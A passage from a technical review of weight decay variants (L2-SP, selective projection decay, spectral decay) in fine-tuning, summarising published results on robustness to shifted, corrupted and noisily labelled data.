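*When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) tests several values of the weight decay coefficient λ in ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet with AdamW. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the length of the weight vector from 340 to 212, but clean accuracy stayed between 74.2% and 74.7%. The largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights rose from 507 to 2,252. If normalisation followed every layer, the shorter weights alone would raise the curvature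 about 2.6-fold, so they may account for much of this 4.4-fold increase. Neither the weight length nor this curvature measures how the outputs respond to a changed image.

None of these pretraining results measures accuracy on corrupted, shifted or attacked inputs.

### A Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights

In fine-tuning, a prior centred on zero ignores what the model has already learned. The pretrained weights w⁰ are a better guess. Centring the Gaussian on them changes the derivation of ordinary weight decay only by putting w − w⁰ in place of w, so the MAP estimate minimises

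$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w^0\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}.$$

The standard deviation σ now describes how far a weight is likely to move during fine-tuning.

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) named this penalty L2-SP, for "starting point", in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. A new task usually needs a new output layer, which has no pretrained weights, so they gave that layer an ordinary L2 penalty with its own coefficient.

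To compare the two penalties, they approximate the fine-tuning loss by a quadratic around its minimum w*. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, the solutions are

$$w_{\text{L2-SP}}=\frac{h\,w^*+\lambda\,w^0}{h+\lambda},\qquad w_{\text{decay}}=\frac{h\,w^*}{h+\lambda}.$$

Suppose a weight is 2.0 after pretraining and the fine-tuning loss is lowest at 2.4. With h = 0.03 and λ = 0.01, L2-SP gives 2.3. Decay towards zero gives 1.8, which is further from the fine-tuning minimum than the pretrained weight was. If the fine-tuning data do not constrain the weight, h is zero, and L2-SP leaves the weight at 2.0 while decay eventually shrinks it to zero.

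In a network trained from scratch, erasing the weights that training doesn't use can protect against corrupted inputs, because those weights are random. In a pretrained network, the weights that fine-tuning doesn't use may encode useful features from pretraining. For instance, a model fine-tuned on photographs may not need the weights that help it recognise drawings, but they could still help if it is later given drawings.

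Fine-tuning is often too short for ordinary weight decay to do this much damage. At a learning rate of 0.00003 and a coefficient of 0.1, AdamW's decay would shrink each weight by about 3% over 10,000 steps. The largest coefficients in the BERT experiments on subgroups were an exception.

Li and colleagues pretrained residual networks on ImageNet or Places 365, a dataset of scene images, and fine-tuned them on smaller image datasets. They then restored the original output layer and measured how much accuracy the network had lost on its pretraining task.

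| Fine-tuning task | Accuracy, decay to zero | Accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on pretraining task, decay to zero | Points lost, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP improved accuracy on the new tasks and prevented most of the forgetting. A variant gives each weight its own prior, which is narrower for weights that strongly affect the network's predictions on the pretraining data. This variant reduced forgetting a little further but was no better on the new tasks. These results show that L2-SP helps a network retain old abilities. They don't show whether it helps on shifted data, because all the test images came from the same sources as the training images.

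Keeping fine-tuned weights close to their pretrained values could help robustness because it limits how much fine-tuning can increase each layer's sensitivity to changes in its input. By the triangle inequality, the spectral norm of a fine-tuned weight matrix is at most the pretrained norm plus the distance the matrix has moved. The resulting Lipschitz bound for the whole network is at least as loose as the one for the pretrained weights, so experiments on shifted data are more informative.

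### Selective projection decay

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that L2-SP fails on shifted data because it pulls on every layer at every step. A strong pull prevents the model from learning the task, and a weak one does too little. Their method, selective projection decay (SPD), decides at each step which layers to pull back. For each layer it computes

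$$c=-g\cdot(w-w^0),$$

where g is the gradient of the loss. If c is negative, moving further from the pretrained weights would raise the loss, and SPD pulls the layer back. If c is positive, the layer moves freely.

The strength of the pull depends on how much farther the latest step moved the layer from its pretrained weights. Suppose a step moves a layer from a distance of 1.00 to 1.02. An SPD coefficient of 1 returns it to 1.00, and a coefficient of 2 brings it to 0.98. A coefficient of 1 in SPD is therefore not comparable to a coefficient of 1 in weight decay. SPD also does not correspond to any fixed Gaussian prior, because the pull depends on the current gradient.

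Tian and colleagues tested both methods on CLIP ViT-Base, a vision model pretrained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned it on the clip art in DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, and tested it on photographs, sketches, paintings and Quickdraw doodles. The table shows selected coefficients.

| Method and coefficient | Distance from pretrained weights | Accuracy on clip art | Average accuracy on other styles |
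|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 0.59 | 79.91% | 41.34% |
| L2-SP, 0.0006 | 0.39 | 79.30% | 41.76% |
| L2-SP, 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.90% | 41.13% |
| L2-SP, 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.74% | 37.20% |
| L2-SP, 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.25% | 14.90% |
| SPD, 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.67% | 45.27% |
| SPD, 1.9 | 0.32 | 80.76% | 45.77% |

The best L2-SP coefficient raised accuracy on the other styles by 0.4 percentage points. This gain is smaller than the variation among the weakest coefficients, which should have had almost no effect. SPD raised accuracy on those styles by up to 4.4 points without lowering it on clip art.

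With SPD, accuracy on the other styles rose steadily as the distance from the pretrained weights fell (correlation −0.96). Tian and colleagues take this as support for their view that staying close to the pretrained weights makes a model more robust. But at the same distance of 0.34, SPD was four points more accurate than L2-SP. Distance alone therefore can't explain the gain, and which layers move must also matter.

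The pattern was similar when they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet. The four shifted test sets were newly collected photographs, photographs that classifiers find hard, artistic renditions, and sketches. The averages below are calculated from the scores on these sets, because two of the printed averages do not match those scores.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 67.68% | 48.6% |
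| Plain fine-tuning | 83.66% | 46.0% |
| L2-SP | 83.44% | 46.1% |
| SPD | 84.21% | 50.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 80.94% | 55.8% |

Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 16 points but lowered it on the shifted sets by almost three points, and L2-SP did not prevent the loss. WiSE-FT did best on shifted data by a wide margin. It trains without a penalty and then averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by about three points.

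L2-SP did help in one test with corrupted images. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Swin-Tiny, a smaller vision transformer, to label every pixel of a photograph, then tested it on photographs altered with fog, blur, noise and brightening. They scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a share of their combined area.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Gaussian noise only |
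|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.03% | 44.00% | 23.21% |
| L2-SP | 73.47% | 56.70% | 39.10% |
| SPD | 74.27% | 60.06% | 44.17% |

L2-SP improved the score by 7 points on clean images and by nearly 13 on corrupted ones, so better overall performance explains only part of the gain on corrupted images. Plain fine-tuning evidently overfitted here, which left more error for any restraint on the weights to correct. Training only small added modules (adapters) and keeping the pretrained weights fixed gave 56.50% on corrupted images, about the same as L2-SP.

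Many large models are now fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps each pretrained matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two narrow trained matrices:

$$W=W^0+BA .$$

Under LoRA, ordinary weight decay already pulls the model towards its pretrained weights W⁰, because it shrinks B and A, and the weights return to W⁰ when the product BA is zero. The formula for attention also applies here, so the L2 penalty acts on the sum of the singular values of the change in weights. SPD can work the same way by selectively pulling B and A towards zero.

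Tian and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about images. SPD scored 1.1 points higher than AdamW's ordinary decay on the original test set. On average, it scored 0.8 points higher on six modified versions of that set and 1.1 points higher on three tests from other sources. The gains on shifted data were no larger than the gain on familiar data. SPD also raised the average accuracy of LLaMA-7B with LoRA from 74.7% to 77.8% on eight reasoning benchmarks, but the fine-tuning data came from the same benchmarks.

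### Spectral decay and wrong labels

Training a network on data with some wrong labels tests whether it learns the true pattern despite the errors. This is a different kind of robustness, because the test inputs are unchanged. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, reported gains in such tests from a form of decay that acts on the singular values of each weight matrix.

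Ordinary decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, while spectral decay subtracts the same amount from each. If a matrix has singular values 4, 1 and 0.1, one step of ordinary decay with a strength of 1% gives 3.96, 0.99 and 0.099. One step of spectral decay with a strength of 0.01 gives 3.99, 0.99 and 0.09. Spectral decay hardly changes the largest value but shrinks the smallest by a tenth, so over many steps the matrix keeps only a few strong directions. It penalizes the sum of the singular values, which is also the penalty that ordinary decay on two matrices imposes on their product. The corresponding prior resembles a Laplace distribution more than a Gaussian.

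Andriianov and colleagues gave 10% to 60% of the training examples random labels, trained for a fixed time without early stopping, and measured accuracy on test data with correct labels. On 3,000 MNIST digits with 60% random labels, spectral decay was up to 17.8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary decay. They also fine-tuned BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, on four text classification tasks, comparing L2-SP with a spectral penalty on the change from the pretrained weights. The spectral penalty gave higher average accuracy on every task at every noise level, by up to 4.6 points.

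Their explanation is that memorising random labels requires many independent directions in the weights, and spectral decay removes weak directions first. This has little bearing on changed inputs, because a matrix with few directions can still stretch an adversarial perturbation strongly along one of them. Spectral decay also shrinks the largest singular value proportionally least, and that value sets the Lipschitz bound. Andriianov and colleagues tested spectral decay in LLaMA models with 124 to 500 million parameters as a way to make the models easier to compress, not as protection against changed inputs.

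### Direct tests at larger scale

A direct test would be to train the same large model several times with different decay coefficients and measure each version on corrupted, shifted or adversarially perturbed inputs. A limited search of the literature found no such test for a large language model. The sets of models that Han and colleagues pretrained would be suitable for one, since the models in each set differ only in the decay coefficient.

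The search found two tests on vision models, both using adversarial training on ImageNet, and their results conflict. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), raising or lowering the weight decay coefficient from its default of 0.05 did not improve robust accuracy for either a vision transformer or ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), a larger coefficient raised the robust accuracy of XCiT, another vision transformer, from 38.78% to 41.78%. Clean accuracy rose by only 0.64 points, to 72.34%, so it barely reflected the gain in robustness, as in Pang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10.

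Differences in training may explain the disagreement. The networks in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* started from strong pretraining and were trained on heavily altered copies of the images, both of which can limit overfitting. XCiT was trained with weak augmentation, which left more overfitting for weight decay to reduce. Adversarial training of a third architecture, PoolFormer, collapsed at the larger coefficient of 0.5, so it had to be trained at 0.05. All these networks are far smaller than current language models, and all were trained with adversarial examples.

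The closest evidence on distribution shift is the sweep of L2-SP on CLIP, which varies only the coefficient. However, L2-SP penalizes distance from the pretrained weights during fine-tuning, so the sweep does not test weight decay in pretraining.

### Why released models cannot settle the question

It is hard to use published models to compare the robustness produced by different decay coefficients, partly because the coefficient hardly varies. According to Han and colleagues, many of the language models whose training settings are known used 0.1.

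Even equal coefficients do not mean equally strong decay, since learning rates and the number of training steps differ between models.

Models trained with different weight decay coefficients also differ in other ways. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the coefficient with the lowest validation loss fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on seven times as much text. If developers tune the coefficient for validation loss, models with weaker decay will tend to have trained on more text, and that could explain a difference in robustness between them and other models.

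Pretraining data can also matter much more than any penalty. After fine-tuning on clip art, paintings, sketches or infographics, CLIP scored between 45% and 61% on photographs but at most 16% on Quickdraw doodles. Tian and colleagues infer that its pretraining data contained few doodles. In the sweep on clip art, the best SPD coefficient changed accuracy on other styles by about four points. A modest difference in pretraining data between two released models could hide an effect of that size.
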